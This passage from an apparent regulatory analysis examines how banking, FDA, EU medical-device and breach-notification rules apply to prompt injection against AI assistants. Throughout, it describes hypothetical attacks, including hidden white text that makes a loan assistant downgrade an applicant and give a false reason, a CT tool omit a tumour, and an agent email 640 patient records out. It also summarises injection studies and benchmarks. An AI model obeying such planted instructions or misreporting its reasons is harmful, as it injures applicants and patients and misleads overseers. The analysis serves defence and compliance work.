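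The framework creates no new expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. They will presumably study it anyway, because it indicates what an examiner may ask about.

It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, each come under two pillars. The questions in the table's last column apply the pillars to the bakery case and do not come from the OCC.

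| Pillar | Components | A question about the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it pay out loans, or only summarise documents? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | How much could a wrong payment cost, and could the bank reverse it? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which tools can it use while it reads an applicant's documents? |
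| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting | Who is responsible for it, and would that person notice a sudden rise in quick reviews? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How quickly could the bank suspend it and find the affected loans? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation; third-party risk; internal audit | Has anyone independent tested it with planted instructions? |

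The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" increase, while the sophistication of the technology matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is sound advice on hidden instructions, and it emphasizes loan payments, which fitted the old definition of a model poorly.

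The cybersecurity component applies the same idea to attackers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of the "attack surface", meaning all the points where an attacker could get in or do harm. Security teams traditionally look for weak passwords, exposed servers and faulty code. The loan assistant may have none of these, but its permission to pay out loans would now count as part of it. The bank can remove that permission to reduce its exposure, which helps against hidden instructions even if no one at the bank knows about them.

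The component on permitted use suggests that a bank document what the assistant is for, what data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and "who or what may invoke it". In the bakery case, the loan officer invoked the assistant as the bank intended. The component does not directly cover who can write the text that the assistant reads. The bank needs to record this too, and the list includes every applicant.

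Performance monitoring is a more promising way to find hidden instructions than the average-based tests that validators ran under SR 11-7. According to Morrison Foerster, it may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Hidden instructions barely affect an average, so only monitoring for rare events has much chance of revealing them.

It is unclear whether the framework names prompt injection. Morrison Foerster's summary of the cybersecurity component doesn't mention it, but may have omitted it. The term could also appear in the framework's testing component, table of illustrative risks or technical lexicon. The framework creates no duties, but if it names the attack, examiners are much more likely to ask about planted instructions.

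The OCC also tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. Examiners already sort a bank's risks into seven categories, including credit, operational and compliance risk, and under the framework, SI can add to any of them. The bakery's bad loan would be a credit risk, the payment after an inadequate review an operational risk, and any resulting breach of consumer law a compliance risk.

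This arrangement is practical because the bank already has staff and limits for each category, but a single weakness could appear in three reports as three small problems. The OCC suggests that the framework may help identify the "transmission channels" through which SI risk affects several categories. That requires someone to be responsible for the assistant as a whole. The American Banker opinion article that criticised SR 26-2 asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its agents "without making a phone call first".

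### Brokers and New York's financial firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms restrict what agents can do, monitor their access and track their actions.

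An agent that follows a hidden instruction exceeds its intended authority, but FINRA's warning describes only that result, not its cause. A firm could respond by giving its agent clearer instructions, which would do little against an attacker who supplies their own. FINRA's report also creates no new legal requirements, so *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* overstates the force of FINRA's guidance on agents by listing it with statutes and regulations as a source of mandatory controls. FINRA's general rule on supervision does bind brokers, and it requires each firm to have a system reasonably designed to keep its business within the law.

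In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services sent a letter about AI and cybersecurity to the insurers, state-chartered banks and other state-licensed firms it supervises. The letter describes four risks: deception of staff using AI, cyberattacks strengthened by AI, theft of the large amounts of personal data that AI systems use, and dependence on suppliers. It does not list hidden instructions as a separate risk, but an attacker could use them to steal data, and a supplier's product could make the attack possible.

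The letter added no requirements either, but it explains how to apply the state's binding cybersecurity regulation, which requires risk assessments, access controls and policies on suppliers. The regulation's definition of a cybersecurity event includes attempts to misuse an information system, whether or not they succeed. A stranger who gets a firm's assistant to act on hidden white text is misusing the system in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the assistant had permission for everything it did, so this definition fits the attack more easily than most in American financial rules.

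### A false reason for refusing a loan

Suppose a nurse applies to the bank for an $18,000 car loan and encloses a letter from a former landlord confirming that she always paid her rent on time. The landlord holds a grudge against her and has added an instruction in white text for any system that reads the letter to rate her as a poor risk and not to mention the letter. The assistant rates applicants from 1 to 10, and ordinary software refuses anyone below 5. The assistant gives her a 3 instead of the 7 she would otherwise have received.

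The software then prompts the assistant for the main reason, and the assistant responds that her debts are high compared with her income. Her debts are actually well within the bank's limits. The bank refuses the loan and sends her a notice giving that reason.

The bank may have broken the law even though no data has left it, nobody has altered a record, and the assistant stayed within its permissions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The notice is false because the nurse's debts did not lower her rating.

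*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* makes this argument in general terms. An injection that silently changes a credit decision can make the stated reason inaccurate, and that inaccuracy may itself be a violation, regardless of any other harm. In a 2023 statement about AI, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly told lenders not to pick a reason from a sample form unless it accurately reflected what they had relied on. The Bureau withdrew that statement in May 2025, but the requirement is in Regulation B itself, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

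The outcome is less certain if a person makes the decision. Suppose the white text had told the assistant to report that the nurse often paid her rent late, and a loan officer read this in the summary and refused the loan for that reason. The notice would give "late rent payments" as the reason, which is untrue about the nurse but accurately describes what the officer considered, so the bank could argue that it had complied with Regulation B. The nurse could dispute this reason much more easily than a vague reference to debt and income, because she knows she paid on time and can send her bank statements.

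Regulation B also excuses an inaccurate notice if it results from an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error and the bank can show that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. The bank must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the problem. A bank would surely argue that the landlord's trick caused an electronic error. Whether the defence succeeded would probably depend on the bank's procedures, and a bank that had never tested its assistant with planted instructions would have little evidence that they were adequate. A court could therefore examine the bank's precautions against hidden instructions even though the rule never mentions security.

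*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* points out that prevention alone isn't enough, because the bank must be able to find and correct a false notice after sending it. The assistant's own explanation of its rating is not reliable evidence for this, since it would be newly generated text. The agent in Reco's test gave a plausible explanation for obeying a planted note. The bank would do better to keep the exact text the assistant received from each document, along with the rating and the stated reason, so that it could rerun the application with one document removed at a time. If the nurse's rating rose from 3 to 7 when a letter that appears to praise her was removed, someone should look at that letter more closely. This is harder when several agents pass work to one another, because the bank must first find out which agent introduced the deciding factor.

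A bank can breach the notice rule over a single $18,000 loan, because the rule applies whatever the size of the loss. But it protects only applicants whom the bank turns down or offers worse terms. The bakery got the loan it wanted, so the bank didn't have to explain its decision and had no reason under the rule to look for the white text in the bakery's accounts.

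## Medical device rules: intended use and cybersecurity

If a hidden instruction removes a penicillin allergy from a patient's summary, a doctor may prescribe penicillin and harm the patient, even though no data has leaked. The FDA's rules seem better suited to this case than HIPAA's because they concern whether a product is safe and effective. But they cover only medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, regardless of what an attacker could make it do.

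### Which tools are devices?

Federal law defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers the intended use mainly from the manufacturer's claims in labels, advertisements and instructions, so an attacker can't change it. If white text hidden in a letter makes a scheduling assistant recommend a drug, the assistant doesn't become a device, because its manufacturer never meant it to recommend drugs.

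In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list among them software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying data. The clinic assistant's work of booking appointments and filing letters probably falls under these exclusions. Its summaries for doctors may fall under another one, for clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet to escape the definition:

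- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate.

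The FDA's examples of output that meets the third criterion include patient summaries, discharge papers and warnings that a drug conflicts with a patient's allergy. Both the assistant that caused the penicillin error and a tool built specifically to prevent it may therefore fall outside device rules.

The FDA also declines to enforce its rules against software that fails only the third criterion, by giving a single recommendation, when just one option is clinically appropriate. In one of the agency's examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A hidden instruction to ignore a hospital stay could lead such software to recommend an antibiotic that won't kill resistant bacteria picked up there.

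| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books appointments and files letters | Not a device | Administration and record-keeping |
| Summarises a patient's record for a doctor | Probably not a device | Supports a decision, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic from the patient's history | FDA doesn't intend to enforce | Only one option is appropriate, and a doctor reviews it |
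| Looks for tumours in a CT scan | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from data in the record | Device | Gives a specific, time-critical output |
| Recommends treatment directly to patients | Device | The user isn't a health professional |

How the FDA treats a tool depends heavily on the kind of data it analyses. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a proposed diagnosis can stay outside the FDA's focus, but if it also analyses the scan, it is a device. An instruction to report no tumour, hidden in white text, could work on either version.

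This line makes sense because a doctor can check a conclusion drawn from written findings more easily than one drawn from the pixels of a scan. But the tools it exempts are mostly the ones most exposed to hidden instructions, because they read letters, notes and reports, where a stranger can most easily plant a sentence.

The fourth criterion only partly addresses this problem. FDA recommends that the software identify its inputs and alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A summary that linked every statement to its source would be easier to check, but if the summary omitted an allergy, there would be no statement to link. FDA also recognises that people who rely on automated systems may fail to act because nothing prompted them to. Because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor do, a well-designed summary tool would probably remain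 exempt even after a successful attack.

The law still gives regulators two ways to address exempt software. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a function back under device rules by issuing an order, after public comment, that finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA can also consider how an exempt function affects a device function in the same product. If a product summarises letters and feeds the summaries to its own diagnostic function, a reviewer could ask what happens when a summary is false. That kind of review wouldn't help with a stand-alone note-taker, and the hospital would have to rely on its own precautions and its duties under HIPAA.

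### Section 524B and cyber devices

A hospital might use a cloud-based tool built on a generative model to analyse a CT scan together with the referral letter and draft a report for the radiologist. If the letter contains an instruction in white text for any system reading it to describe the liver as normal, the draft could omit a tumour. The tool is a medical device because it analyses a medical image.

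It is almost certainly also a "cyber device" under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a cyber device includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that "could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats". The device only has to be vulnerable to some threat, as a cloud-based tool always is, so nobody has to decide whether a sentence is software or an injection flaw.

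A company that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA three main things:

- a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale;
- evidence of processes that provide a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are "cybersecure", including updates and patches;
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components.

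The second is essentially a general duty, so it can cover hidden instructions without naming them. It has more force than most general duties because the FDA can withhold permission to sell the device, and a company that breaches the duty commits a prohibited act under federal law. The "reasonable assurance" standard allows some risk to remain.

The patching duty can't remove the weakness, but the manufacturer could issue updates that add filters, replace the model or stop the tool from reading letters. The bill of materials would help even less, because it might show which model the tool uses but not who can write the text that the model reads.

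The internet condition also doesn't quite fit this attack, because a tool on an isolated hospital computer would still follow instructions in white text in a letter loaded from a disc. Section 524B wouldn't cover a tool that can't connect to the internet, but the FDA's cybersecurity guidance would, because it applies to devices with software whether or not they have a network connection. The guidance also applies to devices that companies can sell without an application.

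### What the cybersecurity guidance recommends

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. The new title reflects the agency's revised quality management rules, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485 and require manufacturers to manage risk and validate their software. The FDA says its security objectives may apply to devices containing AI, among others. These objectives are authenticity (including integrity), authorization, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update and patch the device securely and promptly.

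Checking authenticity helps the manufacturer little, because a genuine letter from a real practice can still contain hidden instructions in white text. Authorization is more relevant, since the writer of a letter has no right to decide what the report says about the liver. But as with HIPAA's access rules, a conventional check would establish only that the tool has permission to read the letter and write the report.

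The guidance states that manufacturers should treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a "reasonably foreseeable" failure and address it in the design. Hidden instructions are now a known weakness of language models, so this expectation applies to any manufacturer that builds on one. The guidance also separates cybersecurity risk from other software risk. A tool that drafts routine reports may seem safe when judged by its ordinary errors but still need extensive security work because it reads text from outsiders.

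Much of that work is threat modelling, in which the manufacturer maps a system, identifies how someone could attack it, and decides on countermeasures. For the CT tool, the manufacturer would first trace all the text that reaches the model, including the referral letter, earlier reports, free-text fields stored with the scan, and any words visible in the image. It would then identify who can write in each of these places. These people might include staff at other hospitals, patients who bring their own documents, and anyone who has broken into the image archive.

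The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume a hospital's network is hostile and that an adversary can alter or replay data sent over it. A manufacturer that extended this assumption to the contents of documents would treat every letter as possibly written by an attacker. It could then have one model analyse the scan without seeing the letter, and a second extract a few fixed facts from the letter, such as the reason for referral. An instruction in the letter could still falsify those facts, but the model analysing the scan would not receive an instruction to ignore a tumour. Words in the image would need a separate countermeasure, such as removing everything outside the part that shows the body.

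A manufacturer could also write a long, competent threat model without considering any of this. If its engineers drew the letter as a single arrow labelled "clinical data", they might encrypt the connection and overlook the contents. Threat modelling depends on someone thinking of the attack, as risk analysis does under HIPAA. Unlike a HIPAA risk analysis, though, the threat model may be examined by an FDA reviewer before the product reaches patients.

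### The draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published separate draft guidance on devices that use AI. It recommends managing safety over a product's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Its cybersecurity section lists seven examples of threats to AI. None is called prompt injection, but one of them may still cover hidden instructions.

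| Threat in the draft | What the attacker does | Does it cover a hidden instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Supplies false or altered data, usually for training | Only on a loose reading |
| Model inversion or stealing | Infers details of the model or copies it | No |
| Model evasion | Crafts an input that makes the model classify it wrongly | Partly |
| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive data | Only when the instruction exposes data |
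| Overfitting | Makes a model depend too closely on particular data | No |
| Model bias | Introduces or exploits bias in the model | No |
| Performance drift | Changes the data so that the model becomes less accurate | No |

Model evasion is the closest match to hidden instructions. In the standard example, an attacker changes a few pixels in a scan so that a classifier labels a malignant tumour benign. White text that makes the CT tool report a normal liver has the same purpose and result. But the draft describes evasion in terms of inaccurate classification, and a tool that leaves an allergy out of a summary or an agent that cancels a biopsy isn't classifying anything.

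The countermeasures differ too. A developer can make a classifier more robust against altered pixels by training it on altered images, and can measure how large a change it withstands. There is no comparable way to measure the size of a planted instruction. An engineer who tested only for pixel changes could truthfully report that the device resists model evasion without ever testing it against planted instructions. The seven threats are only examples, so a careful manufacturer would add planted instructions to the list.

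The draft is evidently not final, since FDA has put it on the "B-list", the lower-priority group of final guidance documents it plans to publish. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A final version could fairly easily add hidden instructions to its list of threats, since manufacturers already have to consider cybersecurity threats in general.

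### Generative AI before the advisory committee

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and again in November 2025. In an executive summary on such devices, the FDA acknowledged "open questions" about how to regulate them and said the document was for discussion and did not set policy. One speaker in 2024, Anil Bhatta of Deloitte Consulting, warned that poorly written prompts might cause an "inadvertent jailbreak" of a device's intended use. Bhatta thought that rules could manage this, according to *Hazards of prompt engineering a concern for regulation of GenAI* (McCarty, 2024). His example concerns an honest user's accident, and a rule about how staff write prompts would not protect a device against instructions hidden in a letter from a stranger.

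In August 2026, the FDA addressed the subject more directly in a discussion paper that followed from those meetings. The paper proposes testing generative AI devices somewhat as doctors are tested, first with examinations and then in conditions closer to practice. The examinations would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", includes prompt injection, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance.

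Naming the attack is progress, but its place in the list could mislead testers. The element also covers emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually drift off the subject, and it penalises a device that refuses too many legitimate requests. These problems mostly come from what users type, so a tester might only check whether a patient can get a diagnostic tool to write a poem. In the cases of the missing allergy and the missing tumour, the tool stays within its scope but does the job badly because it follows a stranger's instructions. To find that, testers would have to plant instructions in letters, scans and records, and compare the results with those from clean copies.

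Two other parts of the proposal would help. Testing would cover the final device as patients and doctors will use it, not just the underlying model, so it would account for filters, permissions and how the software extracts text from documents. A separate element would examine whether agents pause for human approval before doing anything irreversible. This would protect a patient whose biopsy an agent was about to cancel, provided the person reviewing the request understands why the agent made it.

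Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This has an advantage for hidden instructions, because attackers invent new wordings after launch and regular retesting could include them. It would work less well if monitoring consisted mainly of doctors reviewing a random sample of cases, which could miss rare attacks, as could the bank's random sample of loan applications.

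The discussion paper suggests that when a device is built on another company's model, the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information, including details of its guardrails, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product works. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

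It is unclear how many products this would affect. MedTech Dive reported in the second half of 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites a counterexample, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. That design limits what a hidden instruction can do because the model can't rewrite the protocol, although the model could still pass false information to the protocol.

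Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. Another law firm's alert, Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), still advises companies to reconsider tools they have treated as exempt, and singles out documentation and administrative tools that also generate clinical content. The clinic's assistant fits that description fairly well.

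None of the paper is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it doesn't convey even proposed expectations about evidence, or address whether the FDA has the legal authority for these ideas. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### The European rules

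The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from intended use, but it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support that a doctor can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device of at least medium risk, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The antibiotic tool that the FDA does not regulate would probably need that assessment in Europe. A program that only stores or transmits records is still not a device. A note-taking assistant may or may not be a device, depending on whether its manufacturer intends doctors to base treatment on the notes.

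Under the regulation's general safety requirements, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must develop software according to the "state of the art", taking account of information security, and set out the IT security measures needed to run it as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. These requirements don't mention AI, but the state of the art changes, so a manufacturer that could justify ignoring hidden instructions in 2021, when the regulation took effect, can no longer do so.

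The EU's AI Act is more specific. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be secure, and its examples of attacks include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This may be the closest that binding law in these regimes comes to describing a hidden instruction.

The white text in the CT case fits those words well, because it is an input that someone designed and it causes the tool to miss a tumour. The word "designed" also separates the attack from an ordinary letter that happens to confuse the model. The device's purpose is to describe the patient's liver accurately, so missing the tumour still seems to be a mistake, even if the model is meant to follow instructions and did so.

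A better objection is based on the terms the Act adds in brackets, "adversarial examples or model evasion". As in the FDA's draft, these terms usually refer to inputs that fool a classifier. A manufacturer could argue that they narrow the phrase they follow, so that it covers an input that makes a classifier miss a tumour but not a planted sentence that makes an agent send a file elsewhere.

That argument matters less because Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This definition depends on an attack's effect, so it covers the missed tumour, the missing allergy and the misdirected file. The manufacturer might say that a referring doctor is authorised to send letters, but that permission hardly extends to controlling the software that reads them.

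Article 15 also does not require a perfect defence. Its measures against AI-specific attacks apply "where appropriate" and may prevent, detect or control an attack, much as PCI DSS allows merchants to "prevent or mitigate" attacks. A European manufacturer could comply by limiting the tool's permissions and testing it with planted instructions, even if some attacks still succeeded.

Article 15's main weakness is its timing. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Article 15 would apply to them only indirectly, through device legislation. In the meantime, the older Medical Device Regulation applies. Even after 2028, the Article 15 duties for medical devices won't cover a note-taking assistant that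 isn't one.

### What clinical tests have found

Three studies have tested attacks of this kind on medical tasks. In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in medical images, sometimes as text too small or faint for a person to notice. They carried out 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, all of which could read images. All four models were vulnerable, and hidden text could make a model overlook a visible lesion. The study is the best evidence that the FDA's distinction between images and text offers little protection, because an image can contain text. However, it tested general-purpose models, not cleared devices.

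In a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, researchers simulated 216 conversations offering advice to patients. Half contained injected instructions to recommend something unsafe or unsuitable. The attacks succeeded in 102 of those 108 conversations (94.4%). In scenarios with the most dangerous advice, such as recommending thalidomide during pregnancy, they succeeded in 33 of 36.

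Those conversations used small, cheap models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers then made five attempts on each of three flagship models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 14 of the 15 attempts succeeded. So the weakness wasn't confined to cheap models in 2025, though 15 attempts are far too few to rank the three flagship models.

The third study, *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), comes closest to measuring harm to patients. It is a benchmark of 9,697 medical questions and tasks, most of them harmless or borderline cases included for comparison. Direct attacks appear in 644 and indirect attacks in 582. In the indirect cases, the model answers a clinical question using reference documents, at least one of which has been poisoned, for example with a false update to a treatment guideline.

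An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for potential harm. The usual measure of attack success counts every answer that scores 2 or more. The researchers added a stricter measure that counts only serious harm, a score of 3 or 4. The table shows results for indirect attacks on six of the 13 models, without added defences.

| Model | Type | Score of 2 or more | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | General | 59.4% | 1.6% |
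| Qwen-2.5 72B | General | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | Medical | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | Medical | 92.2% | 64.1% |

The first two models in the table followed poisoned documents about as often as Llama did, but their answers were much less dangerous. Lee and colleagues say that many of the milder failures involved framing, citations or formatting rather than advice a doctor might act on. A manufacturer that reported only how often attacks succeed would therefore tell a regulator little about the danger to patients.

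All six medically trained models produced serious harm more often than six of the seven general ones. This may be partly because they are older and some are based on older models, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a model with a medical name is safer against this attack.

Direct attacks caused serious harm far more often than indirect ones, in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, indirect attacks succeeded much more often. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including what counts as success, so neither establishes which kind of attack is worse in general.

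The defences had mixed results. Telling the model to give its standing instructions priority over documents cut the rate of serious harm from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5 72B, but raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% for MMed-Llama. A combination of filters cut the rate from 53.1% to 37.5% for Meditron 70B, but the share of harmless questions that model wrongly refused rose from 16.0% to 33.6%. The researchers describe these defences as diagnostic tools and don't recommend them for use in hospitals.

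The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers ran the models on a tenth of the benchmark, and their 8,515 judgements work out at 131 attacks for each combination of model and defence. About half of these were indirect, so Qwen's 1.6% represents a single answer. More than a quarter of the judge's verdicts were malformed, and the researchers counted those as unsafe, which may have inflated some of the higher rates. Other AI judges agreed with the first in only 75% to 78.5% of cases on whether an indirect attack had caused serious harm. Every indirect test began with the poisoned document already supplied to the model, so the results don't measure how often an attacker could get it there.

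None of the three studies includes the leading models of late 2026. MPIB, the newest, tested only older open-weight models, which anyone can download. The general tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that current models would do much better, with ready-made attacks succeeding in around 1% of cases or fewer. But those tests used office, browser and coding tasks, in which a successful attack usually triggers a visible action such as sending a file. A poisoned guideline contains a plausible medical claim and may not look like an instruction, so a model trained to ignore planted instructions could still rely on it.

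## When a hidden instruction must be reported

Most of the duties described so far apply before an attack. Others require an organisation to notify a regulator, its customers or the public once something has gone wrong. Regulators learn how common an attack is largely from the reports they receive.

The test case is a group of 30 hospitals listed on an American stock exchange. Its assistant, like the clinic's, reads incoming letters, summarises records for doctors and sends documents to other practices. The assistant reads a referral letter that contains a line in white text. Depending on the line's content and the assistant's response, records may leave the hospital, a patient may be harmed, or nothing may happen.

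### Triggers, clocks and recipients

The HIPAA breach entries in the table come from eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. The bank incident entries come from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a rule that the OCC still listed in June 2026. The entry on Form 8-K, which listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce important events to investors, follows Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

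| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA security incident | Attempted or successful unauthorised access, use or disclosure, among others | None set by the rule | Internal record; a vendor must tell the hospital |
| HIPAA breach, 500 or more people | Disclosure or use that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit, unless compromise is improbable | 60 days from discovery at most | Patients and HHS; also the media if more than 500 live in one state |
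| HIPAA breach, fewer than 500 people | The same | Patients: 60 days from discovery at most. HHS: 60 days after the year ends | Patients and HHS |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | SEC and the public |
| Card brand rules | Known or suspected compromise of account data | Immediately; Mastercard gives the merchant's bank 24 hours | Merchant's bank, then the card brand |
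| FDA, manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days; five working days in urgent cases | FDA |
| FDA, hospitals | Death or serious injury | Ten working days | Manufacturer; also FDA for deaths |
| EU device rules | Serious incident | 15 days; ten for a death; two for a serious public health threat | National authority |
| US bank incident rule | Actual harm that materially disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies | Main federal regulator |
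| US bank suppliers | Material disruption of a service for four hours or more | As soon as possible | Affected banks |
| Suspicious activity report | Suspected crime of $5,000 or more with a known suspect | 30 days after detection | US Treasury |
| EU financial firms | Major computer-related incident | Four hours after classifying it, and 24 hours after learning of it at most | National supervisor |
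| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Qualifying incident at a critical infrastructure organisation | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

The short deadlines are less strict than they look because they start only after the organization has assessed the incident. A bank that takes three weeks to work out what its assistant did has 36 hours from the end of those three weeks. The SEC's four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, although it must not delay that decision unreasonably. HIPAA's deadline is longer but harder to postpone, because it runs from the day the hospital would have known of the breach if it had exercised reasonable diligence. The starting point may matter more than the length for hidden instructions, since the attack can look like ordinary work for weeks.

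### Authorised programs and unauthorised acts

HHS explains that a security incident under HIPAA is any "attempted or successful unauthorized access" to information, or its unauthorised use, disclosure, alteration or destruction. Interfering with how a system operates also counts. As with the access rules, a lawyer could argue that an authorised program took authorised actions, so no incident occurred.

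This argument is weak when a record reaches an outsider with no right to it. It also doesn't release the hospital from the duty that matters most to patients, which is to notify them of a breach. HIPAA defines a breach as any acquisition, access, use or disclosure "in a manner not permitted" under its Privacy Rule that compromises the information. The definition doesn't contain the word "unauthorised". The Privacy Rule permits disclosures for listed purposes such as treatment and payment, and emailing a record to a thief is not one of them, whatever the assistant's settings.

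Kaiser Foundation Health Plan's April 2024 breach report is a useful precedent for reporting a breach when nobody has broken in. Tracking tools that Kaiser had installed on its own websites and apps passed data to outside companies, affecting 13.4 million people. Kaiser reported this as a breach even though the tools worked as their makers intended. It is listed as "Unauthorized Access/Disclosure" on HHS's *Breach Portal*, the public list of large breaches.

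The other regimes differ in how much room they leave for the argument. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", but when it adopted the definition in 2023 it explained that an accidental exposure of customer data could qualify. Mastercard's rules cover unauthorised access to account data and also unauthorised manipulation of controls such as spending limits, which would include a case where a stranger's instructions caused an agent to raise a limit. The American banking agencies avoid the problem by including incidents "from whatever cause". European financial rules refer to events that the firm did not plan, which would include an agent obeying white text hidden in a stranger's letter.

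### When records leave the hospital

The line in the letter might be an instruction to send the records of everyone on that day's appointment list to an outside address. If the assistant follows it, the records of 640 patients go out in readable form.

HIPAA presumes that this is a breach. To rebut the presumption, the group has to show a low probability that the information was compromised, using a risk assessment that covers at least four factors:

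- **The information involved.** Full records contain names and diagnoses, so nobody needs to work out whose they are.
- **The recipient.** A stranger who planted an instruction is about the worst recipient possible. Another hospital, with its own duty of confidentiality, would be much better.
- **Whether anyone acquired or viewed the data.** The outside mail server accepted the message, so the group has to assume that someone has it.
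- **Mitigation.** After an honest mistake the recipient might confirm in writing that they deleted the file. A thief's assurance would be worth nothing.

The definition of a breach has three exclusions, and none covers this case. The first is for a member of staff, or someone acting under the hospital's authority, who opens a record unintentionally and in good faith. Software is neither, and the exclusion doesn't apply if an impermissible disclosure follows. The second is for accidental disclosures between authorised people within the same organisation. The third applies when the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information, for example if the attacker mistyped the address and the message bounced.

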